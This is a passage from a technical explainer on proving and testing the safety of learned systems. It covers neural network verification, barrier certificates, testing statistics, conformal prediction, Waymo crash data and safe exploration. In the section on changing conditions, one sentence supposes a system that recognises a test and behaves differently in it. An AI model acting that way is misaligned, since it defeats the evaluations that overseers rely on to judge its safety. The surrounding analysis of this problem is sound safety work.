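| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of parameters. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs, which can vary only within small ranges. The property to verify is that the vehicle in the generated image appears at roughly the requested distance. For the aircraft parts, some properties require the predicted lifetime to stay within a given range, and others require it to move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but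 its inclusion does not mean that any tool could prove much about it.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that the label stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose labels a verifier can prove robust. According to the competition's figures, a network trained specifically to be verifiable labelled 84% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its certified accuracy was 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%, had an accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 35%. Both networks are less accurate than good ordinary classifiers, so training for provable robustness reduces accuracy.

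### From one decision to a whole journey

A robot operates in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. Proving a property of a single decision is therefore not enough to show that the robot is safe. The designers need to know the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its permitted starting states. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe state.

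Suppose the robot follows a painted line beside the stairwell and must stay within 1 metre of it. Let *x* be its distance from the line in metres, negative on one side and positive on the other. At each step, the network's steering halves this distance, and then the uneven floor pushes the robot up to 0.2 metres either way:

x(next) = 0.5x + d, with d between −0.2 and 0.2

If the robot starts within 0.5 metres of the line, it is within 0.45 metres after one step and 0.425 after two, and this bound keeps shrinking towards 0.4. The reachable set therefore stays within 0.5 metres of the line, well inside the 1-metre limit.

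Real reachable sets rarely have simple shapes, so verification tools enclose them in slightly larger sets that do. The excess can grow with each step until the enclosure includes an unsafe state that the system could never reach. A step-by-step calculation also covers only a limited period.

A barrier certificate avoids the step-by-step calculation. It is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

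1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every permitted starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B is also at least 0 in the next state, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed limits.

The system starts where B is at least 0 and can never reach a state where B is negative, so it never becomes unsafe. For the robot, B(x) = 0.9 − |x| works. B is at least 0.4 at the start and below −0.1 in every unsafe state, which is more than 1 metre from the line. If the robot is within 0.9 metres of the line, the next step leaves it within 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.65 metres, where B is at least 0.25, so the robot stays safe on a journey of any length.

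Finding a barrier for a complicated system is harder than checking one, so designers can train a second neural network to serve as B. They then use a verifier to search for states where a condition fails, add those states to the training data and try again. If the final check succeeds, the barrier is valid however the network was trained.

The 2026 competition included 12 questions about such neural certificates, for systems with two to six state variables. The researchers who contributed the questions had combined the certificate, the policy and the world model into a single network so that ordinary verifiers could handle them. Three tools answered all 12, and half of the certificates turned out to be invalid, so training produces only a candidate certificate. These networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, partly because a certificate must work across the whole state space rather than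 near one example.

### Trusting the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate, an early prototype with a known bug, 955 times. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect because another tool has to find a counterexample first. Some of the competition's questions therefore have deliberately hidden counterexamples.

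A better solution is for the verifier to write its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. For the robot's speed network, the proof could consist of the three cases and the inequality for each. The checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that the arithmetic is right. Designers would then need to trust the checker but not the verifier. People could read a short checker in full, or verify it as Klein and colleagues verified the seL4 kernel.

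This would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The competition's organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, but it is hard to know how far to trust a large program that an AI wrote so quickly. They describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Safety for all time from a sample of disturbances

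The third barrier condition must hold for the worst disturbance that can occur, which can make a guarantee very pessimistic when the worst disturbances are rare. But designers often don't know how rare they are. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows how to use a sample of measured disturbances instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

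Wu and colleagues first ask when permanent safety is possible. A robust invariant set is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. The states within 0.9 metres of the line form one if the floor pushes the robot by at most 0.2 metres. Wu and colleagues prove that if no such set exists, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state. For example, if pushes of up to 0.6 metres are possible, three pushes of almost that size in the same direction can carry the robot from the line to more than 1 metre away. A robot that drives for ever will eventually fall, even if this happens only once in a billion tries.

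If a robust invariant set exists, the method first computes one, which requires knowing the range of possible disturbances but not their probabilities. The method then looks for a function *h* that is zero or negative outside the safe region and that grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at each step until the system enters the invariant set. Since *h* cannot exceed some maximum H, a system starting from a state where *h* is at least β enters the invariant set within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log(γ)⌋ + 1 steps.

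The method checks the growth condition only for M measured disturbances, where

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

Here *m* is the number of adjustable coefficients in *h*. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the system then stays safe for ever with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᴷ

For instance, with ε = 3%, δ = 0.1% and 15 coefficients, about 1,460 measurements are enough. The guaranteed probability is 86% if K is 5 and 63% if K is 15. K counts only the steps before the system enters the invariant set, so the guarantee does not weaken afterwards. An earlier method guarantees a probability of 0.97ᴺ over N steps, which falls to about 5% after 100 steps.

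Using samples can greatly enlarge the region with a useful guarantee. In one of nine test systems, the invariant set covered 10% of the safe region, while the states with a guarantee of at least 80% covered 43%.

The assumptions are strong, however. The designers must know the range of possible disturbances and exactly how the system responds to each one. The disturbances must also be independent and come from a distribution that never changes. The samples provide information only about how likely the disturbances are, so they do not help if a new floor polish makes the robot respond differently. The implementation also requires the system's equations to be polynomials, so it cannot directly handle a policy made of ReLUs.

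### The perception gap

All these proofs start from a set of inputs that someone can describe. People can describe a set of distances and speeds, but not the set of pictures of a pedestrian or the robot's pictures of a stairwell. Proofs of local robustness avoid this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled and covering only tiny changes to it. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover a photograph of another pedestrian.

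One way to avoid stating properties in terms of pixels is to add a network that generates images. Researchers did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They placed an image generator in front of it, so that the combined network takes in the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. They can then state properties in terms of position and heading. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it needs one more environment assumption, that real camera images are sufficiently similar to the generated ones.

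Another approach is to write a perception contract, which gives, for each true state of the world, the set of readings that the camera system may report. For a car, the contract might require the reported distance to be between 18 and 22 metres when the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away. Designers can prove that the car stays safe as long as the readings satisfy the contract. But they cannot prove that the readings satisfy it, and can only test this against data.

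*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a system that used this idea in reverse to correct perception errors while a simulated car was driving. From each reading, the system estimated which true states were possible and acted on the riskiest. It kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had behaved unsafely. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned contract did not always match the real readings.

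### The mathematical network and the running program

Many verification algorithms treat a network as a formula with exact real numbers, but computers round their results, so the order of the calculations can affect the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two correct programs running the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs.

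This matters when an output is very close to the limit. The organisers of the 2026 competition checked every counterexample with the same version of the same software, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle the closest cases for every implementation. Designers can leave room for rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than they need. The robot's speed network never exceeds 2 in exact arithmetic, so a tiny rounding error cannot take it past 2.5. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can also account for rounding errors in their proofs. Designers must still trust the processor, the sensors and the code that runs the network, much as users of the seL4 kernel must trust the hardware it runs on.

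### Why larger networks cost so much more

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to Großmann (2026) in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. As with general robust decision processes, no known method is fast in every case, although a proposed counterexample is quick to check.

One of the competition's sets of questions illustrates why by turning logical puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of "true" and "false" for a list of variables can satisfy many conditions at once. The network produces a forbidden output exactly when such a choice exists. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which would resolve one of the hardest open problems in computer science.

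For transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, the worst case can be much harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version, the unique-hard-attention transformer. Each attention step in this version selects only the highest-scoring position in a text, whereas an ordinary transformer combines information from many positions. The paper examines one of the simplest questions about such a network, whether it accepts at least one text.

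This problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can check whether a text correctly lists the numbers in order from 0 to about 2 to the power 2ᴺ, and the transformer's size grows only moderately with N. When N is 10, the last number has 309 digits. The shortest text that the network accepts may contain about that many symbols, so searching for it by trying out texts is infeasible.

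It is unclear how far these results apply to real models. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) notes that real transformers use a different kind of attention, but that they often concentrate it on very few positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that their result also holds when the simplified transformers calculate with limited precision, as real hardware does. However, the hardest cases involve texts far longer than any real model can read. As Großmann points out, such worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. For example, verifiers now answer every standard question about the ACAS Xu networks within two minutes. Under the usual assumptions, the results do rule out an efficient method that works for every network. For arbitrary programs, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve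 it in every case.

### Large language models

The proofs closest to language models concern much smaller networks. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses sentences in which users ask whether they are talking to a robot, or ask for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a separate network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The verifier checks only this small network, for all inputs in a box that contains the lists for a sentence and several rewordings of it. It does not prove that every possible rewording falls inside the box.

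The competition also included transformers that classify images, which their developers had made small so that verification would be feasible. These models had two or three layers and three attention heads (the units that combine information from different positions), and they labelled about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Researchers have also begun work on language models. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, a method intended for large GPT-type models.

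The competition report describes no questions about the text that a language model writes. Proving that a chatbot never gives dangerous instructions would require a formal definition of safety, and Ammann considers natural language too open for one. The proof would also have to cover every prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. A verifier would have to check nearly all of them in large groups, as it does with the infinitely many inputs of a small network, but nobody has yet described groups of prompts that are both large enough and precise enough.

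## Inferring safety from tests

A driving system or a language model may be far too large for any verifier to check, but its designers can still run it and count the failures. Testing requires neither a formula for the policy nor a model of the environment. But it supports only claims about probabilities, and these hold only if the test conditions match those of use.

### What a clean record proves

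Let *p* be the unknown probability that the delivery robot's wheels slip in any one cell, and assume that slips in different cells are independent. The robot then crosses *n* cells without a slip with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does so, the testers can reject every value of *p* that made this outcome less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left-hand side is almost equal to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the solution is

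p ≈ 3/n

If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim a slip rate below 1%, the designers need about 300 cells without a slip. Bengio and colleagues' method switched to the 1% floor after 35 cells without a slip, which support only a claim that the rate is below about 8% at the same confidence.

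The 95% describes the testing procedure, not this particular floor. If the true slip rate is 1% or more, testers who follow the rule will wrongly approve the floor at most 5% of the time. To give a probability that this floor is safe, they would also need a prior, as in the Bayesian calculations.

The rule is easy to misuse. One slip raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the designers would then need about 470 cells instead of 300. If they instead restart the count after every slip, they will eventually collect 300 clean cells even on a floor with a 2% slip rate, so the result is meaningless. Driving over the same dry patch 300 times doesn't help either, because those trials are not independent samples of the floor.

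Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

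That is the most favourable case, since it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much easier to study because there are about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

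The calculation also assumes that neither the cars nor their use changes during the test. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, who defends the RAND argument but states this condition explicitly. His defence also covers only the case where accident-free driving is the sole evidence of safety. Developers usually have other evidence, but they have to justify the weight they give it.

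### One failure in a billion hours

For aircraft, engineers commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure to show this. That would take one aircraft flying non-stop about 340,000 years, or 10,000 aircraft about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether anything could shorten such a test. They used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A single copy of a system that only just met that requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure.

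Extrapolating from progress in removing bugs doesn't avoid the need for long tests, because rarer bugs take longer to appear. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Even if that trend held far beyond the data, the program would meet the requirement only after programmers removed 23 bugs, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

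Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a day in use and testers can run it ten times a second, they could demonstrate the required reliability in 1.3 years. A flight-control computer already processes at least ten inputs a second in use, so testers have little room to speed it up. Testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

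Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify that assumption at rates as low as one failure in a billion hours. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers could check each program in about 300,000 hours. But programmers may misread the same ambiguous requirement or find the same calculation hard, and then both programs fail together. To rule out such shared failures at a rate of one in a billion hours, testers would need the same impossible test that a single program would require.

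Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian analysis. If testers start with no preference among possible failure rates and then observe *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another *s* hours is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the probability of surviving the next thousand is therefore only one half. Testers can claim more only if they have strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

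In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest". Modest levels can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard instead. The 1993 arguments rule out using testing as the sole evidence for extremely low failure rates.

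### Why training data give weak guarantees

A network's accuracy on its training data does not show how reliable it is, because training selected the network for doing well on that data. Even if the robot's camera network classified a million training images correctly, the rule of three could not be used to infer an error rate below 3 in a million, since a network that had memorised those images would have the same perfect record.

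Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds, which Wu and colleagues used for samples of disturbances, allow for this selection. In the simplest case, training picks a network from a finite class of N possible networks, and the chosen network makes no errors on *n* independent examples. Any one network whose true error rate exceeds ε gets all *n* examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). The probability that *at least one* such network in the class does so is at most N times as large. To keep this below δ, the designers need

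n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^(32,000,000) different forms, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22 million. For an error bound ε of 0.1%, the designers need 22 million divided by 0.001, or roughly 22 billion examples. Raising the confidence from 50% to 95% adds only a few thousand. If the network makes some errors on its training data, the standard bound has 2ε² instead of ε in the denominator, and the requirement rises to about 11 trillion examples.

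The numbers are so large because the bound must hold for every network in the class, including those that have memorised their examples. Real networks often perform well with far less training data, and researchers have derived tighter bounds by considering which networks training is likely to produce. The simple bound shows that a perfect training score proves very little by itself, but it does not show that the network is bad.

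A held-out test set needs far fewer examples. The designers set some examples aside and test the network on them only after training is finished. Because they test only one fixed network, N is 1 and ln N is zero. The formula then reduces to the rule of three, and 3,000 examples without an error support the same 0.1% bound, however many parameters the network has.

The saving holds only if the examples don't influence the choice of network. If the designers test 1,000 finished versions and keep one that makes no errors, N is 1,000 and they need about 9,900 examples. If they study the errors and adjust the network to remove them, the test set gradually becomes training data.

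Even a perfectly managed test set covers only the distribution the designers drew it from. If every test image shows a dry floor in daylight, the 0.1% bound applies only to those conditions.

### Conformal prediction

A bound on the average error rate does not show how reliable the robot's present prediction is. Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any model. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

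For example, a network predicts where the robot will stop when it brakes. The designers want a margin that contains the true stopping point 95% of the time.

1. They set aside 99 braking runs that played no part in training.
2. They measure how far each prediction was from the true stopping point.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, which might be 4 centimetres.
4. From then on, they predict that the robot will stop within 4 centimetres of the network's answer.

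With *n* calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α, the error bound is the calibration error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee needs no formula for the errors, only that all orders of the calibration errors and the next run's error are equally likely. For example, with 99 calibration runs and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The next run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound.

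Runs are *exchangeable* if all orders of them are equally likely, as is the case for independent runs from an unchanging source. If the cleaners polish the floor after calibration, the new run is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If every stop on the polished floor is 5 centimetres off, a margin of 4 centimetres never contains the true stopping point, and the calculation does not detect the failure.

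The 95% is also an average over situations. If a tenth of all stops happen beside the stairwell, the method could be right for 59% of those stops and 99% of the others, and still be right 95% of the time overall. Designers who care about the stairwell need separate calibration data for it.

A moving robot raises a further problem because each position depends on the one before. Ma and colleagues give each whole journey a single score, the largest weighted error at any step, so that only whole journeys have to be exchangeable. One could also calibrate every step separately and add up the permitted miss rates, but a total miss rate of 5% over 100 steps allows only 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 calibration runs and very wide margins.

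One method combines conformal prediction with reachability analysis. A network learns how the system moves, conformal prediction surrounds each predicted state with a margin, and a verifier checks that the enlarged region stays free of unsafe states for a set number of steps. In tests on seven control tasks, including lane following and flying a drone, the method reportedly gave stronger provable guarantees than the methods it was compared with. It is an advance over methods such as that of Wu and colleagues because designers don't need to know the equations of motion. However, they must assume that trajectories in use come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

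### When the conditions change

Test results cannot set an upper limit on a system's error rate in use if there is no restriction on how the conditions of use may differ from the test conditions. Suppose a robot is tested in two buildings and brakes perfectly in every situation the testers try. In one building it also brakes perfectly on wet tiles, which nobody tried, and in the other it always slides on them. The test results are the same in both buildings, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two. If the robot then works only on wet tiles, its failure rate is 0% in one building and 100% in the other.

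More testing alone cannot bound the risk of failure in deployment when conditions there may differ from those in the tests. The same problem arises if the system can recognise a test and behave differently in it. To obtain a bound, designers must also assume a limit on how much conditions can change, and several kinds of assumption are enough.

| Assumption about the change | What follows for a test error rate of 0.1% |
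|---|---|
| No event becomes more than 2 percentage points more likely | The error rate in use is at most 2.1% |
| No situation becomes more than 10 times as common | The error rate in use is at most 1% |
| Only the mix of known situations changes, in a known way | The designers can recalculate the rate from the test results |

The limit of 2 percentage points also preserves most of conformal prediction's 95% guarantee, which falls to no less than 93%. This limit allows entirely new situations as long as they are rare. Limiting how much more common a situation may become works better when the test already included the dangerous cases, but it assumes that nothing will happen in deployment that could never have occurred in the test.

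The last row applies when the risk in each situation stays the same and only the frequencies of the situations change. Say the robot fails on 0.1% of carpeted trips and 2% of tiled ones. In a test where 90% of trips are carpeted and the rest are tiled, it fails on 0.29% of trips. If the owner moves it to a building where 80% of trips are tiled, the designers can predict a failure rate of 1.62% without another test. The prediction will be wrong if the new tiles are more slippery than the old ones.

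Designers can also assume that behaviour changes gradually. If each extra tenth of a millimetre of water adds at most 5 centimetres to the stopping distance, they can use tests on a slightly damp floor to calculate the longest possible stopping distance on a slightly wetter one. Proofs of local robustness give a similar limit on how much small changes to an image can affect the system's output.

All these restrictions belong to φ, the environment assumptions. A device can check how often wet floors occur, but people need trials on wet floors to learn whether the robot fails more often on them.

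### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most complete real-world record of a learned system in a dangerous job. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

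| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation for rare events, which treats the human benchmark as exact. The reductions are too large to be due to chance alone, so the main doubts are about the benchmark.

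Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of the miles that people drive in the same counties. The rate covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights each district by how much its own cars drive there. This applies the reweighting for a known change in the mix of situations to human drivers. The available data do not allow the same adjustment for time of day.

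People also fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that never reach the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those figures are probably slightly too low.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection from some critics that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The result might therefore mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The pattern of crashes does not fit this explanation well. Emergency braking mostly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, but Waymo's injury crashes fell by only 48%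 in rear-end collisions, compared with 96% at intersections. Waymo also had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent cars in an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, although Waymo itself took part in the study.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American car insurers' research body, found similar results. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a human driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury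 crashes was 81% lower.

The average combined cities with different results. In Austin, the robotaxis' crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The institute's president, David Harkey, also warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion, Infobae reports.

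#### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even without any deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. The three crashes in the most serious category include any fatal ones that Waymo has been able to classify, but these numbers are too small to show whether the death rate is half the human rate or equal to it.

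Deaths have plausibly fallen by about as much as serious injuries, since driverless cars do not speed and are not impaired by alcohol. But this inference assumes that the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is about the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. A rare software fault that causes unusually severe crashes would make that assumption false without showing up in the figures so far.

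#### Software updates

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool versions of other safety technologies. The pooled miles measure how Waymo's service has affected safety so far, but they are much weaker evidence about a new version, because an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not reveal.

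Waymo's figures through March 2026 covered 220.6 million miles, with 0.71 injury crashes per million. The next 50.7 million miles had 27 such crashes, or 0.53 per million. The 95% interval for the newer rate, 0.35 to 0.77, includes the old rate, so the drop could be due to chance. The human benchmark was also lower for the added miles, so easier streets may explain part of the drop.

Those miles added no crashes with a serious injury, whereas human drivers would have had seven or eight over the same distance. By the rule of three, the new miles alone support a reduction of at least about 60%, compared with at least 85% for the pooled record. Some recent crashes may still lack the police report that Waymo uses to classify them. A single quarter may also include several software releases.

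#### Freeways

The figures cover only surface streets. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone and another tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic. The department called this an imminent danger to public safety, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

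Waymo also recalled 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. A second recall concerned a car that stopped at a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and drove forward into a crash. Waymo corrected the fault with a software update, so the evidence from earlier miles came from a slightly different system.

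These incidents don't contradict the crash reductions on city streets, but they show why regulators could not assume similar reductions on freeways, even after hundreds of millions of miles.

### Simulating rare accidents

A simulator can run many journeys at once and repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. But plain simulation is inefficient because most journeys are uneventful. Suppose the robot falls only if it slips in three particular cells in a row, with a 1% chance of slipping in each. The probability of a fall is 0.01³, or one in a million, so testers would need to simulate about a million journeys, on average, to see one fall.

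*Importance sampling* makes accidents more common in the simulator and then corrects for this in the result. If the testers raise the slip probability to 50%, one trip in eight ends in a fall. Each simulated fall then counts not as 1 but as the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the simulator:

(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008

Multiplying this by one in eight gives one in a million, the correct answer. A thousand trips produce about 125 falls and an estimate typically within about 8% of the truth. Plain simulation would need around 140 million trips for the same precision.

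Another technique, called splitting, divides the accident into stages. The testers save every trip in which the robot has slipped once, start many new trips from that point, and do the same after the next slip. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of a fall. Designers can also use a program to search for disturbances that cause a failure. This helps find faults but doesn't by itself show how likely they are.

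These estimates are precise for the simulator but may be wrong for the real building. If the real chance of a slip is 2% per cell instead of 1%, the chance of three in a row is eight times the estimate. Dependence between slips matters even more. If one trip in a thousand meets a long wet patch on which the wheels slip in every cell, the true probability of a fall is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the estimate. Running the same simulation more times would not correct this error.

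Waymo has too little road data on deaths, so it has used simulation to study them. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes. But the researchers selected crashes that people had caused, so the set contains none that only a driverless car would cause, such as a crash that begins when the software fails to retain an officer's signal.

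Engineers can check a simulator against real events that happen often enough to measure, such as ordinary braking or near misses. If its predictions match, they have more reason to trust it about rarer events, though the physics or other drivers' behaviour may differ in those cases. Kalra and Paddock called for new methods of this kind because test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence, but they warned that uncertainty would remain even with such methods.

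## Keeping a system safe while it goes on learning

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out which actions are dangerous partly by taking them. It can learn from bumping into a padded wall, but not from a fall that destroys it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that most reinforcement learning algorithms guarantee a good policy only in the long run, and the policies they try before then may break the machine or harm people. Safe exploration is the problem of collecting enough experience to learn without ever making an irreversible mistake.

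### What the designers must know in advance

Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction and must turn left or right. One corridor begins with a drop that the robot's sensors cannot detect. In building A the drop is on the left, and in building B it is on the right. The robot has the same information in both buildings, so any learning algorithm makes it turn left with the same probability *q* in both. It falls with probability *q* in building A and 1 − *q* in building B, and the larger of these is at least 50%.

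A better algorithm would not help, because the robot cannot tell the two buildings apart until it falls. If both corridors might have a drop, the designers cannot guarantee that the robot will be safe in either. They could keep it safe at the junction, but then it would never find out which corridor it can use.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration without any assumptions "a hopeless task". Several kinds of prior knowledge make it possible:

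- a safe starting region, meaning at least one place or action that the designers already know to be safe
- smoothness, meaning a known limit on how much the effects of two similar actions can differ
- a backup controller that can keep the machine safe from a known set of states
- a pessimistic model, which allows for everything the environment might do, so that designers can work out in advance which actions could lead to harm

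Most methods need more than one of these kinds of prior knowledge. A robot needs a known safe region to start in, and it needs further knowledge, such as that the floor varies smoothly, to judge whether it can safely leave that region.

### Expanding a region known to be safe

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that combines a safe starting region with an assumption of smoothness. Suppose the robot's charging station is at one end of a corridor and the stairwell begins 14 metres away. The designers' proofs assume that the wheels slip in at most 5% of cells. The designers want the robot to find out where this assumption holds without driving on any stretch of floor where it fails.

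Let the grip f(x) be the percentage of cells that the robot crosses without slipping at *x* metres from the charging station. The floor is safe where f(x) is at least h = 95%. The designers assume that the grip changes by at most L = 0.5 percentage points per metre.

SafeOpt estimates *f* with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. After each measurement, it gives every point on the floor an estimated grip and a standard deviation, which is small near the measurements and larger further away. A multiple of the standard deviation on either side of the estimate gives a confidence interval, with a lower end ℓ(x) and an upper end u(x). The algorithm then repeats these steps:

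1. It adds a new point x′ to the safe set if some point *x* already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two points.
2. It lists the safe points where another measurement might allow the set to grow, and those that might be the best point overall.
3. It measures whichever of these points has the widest confidence interval.
4. It stops when none of these intervals is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

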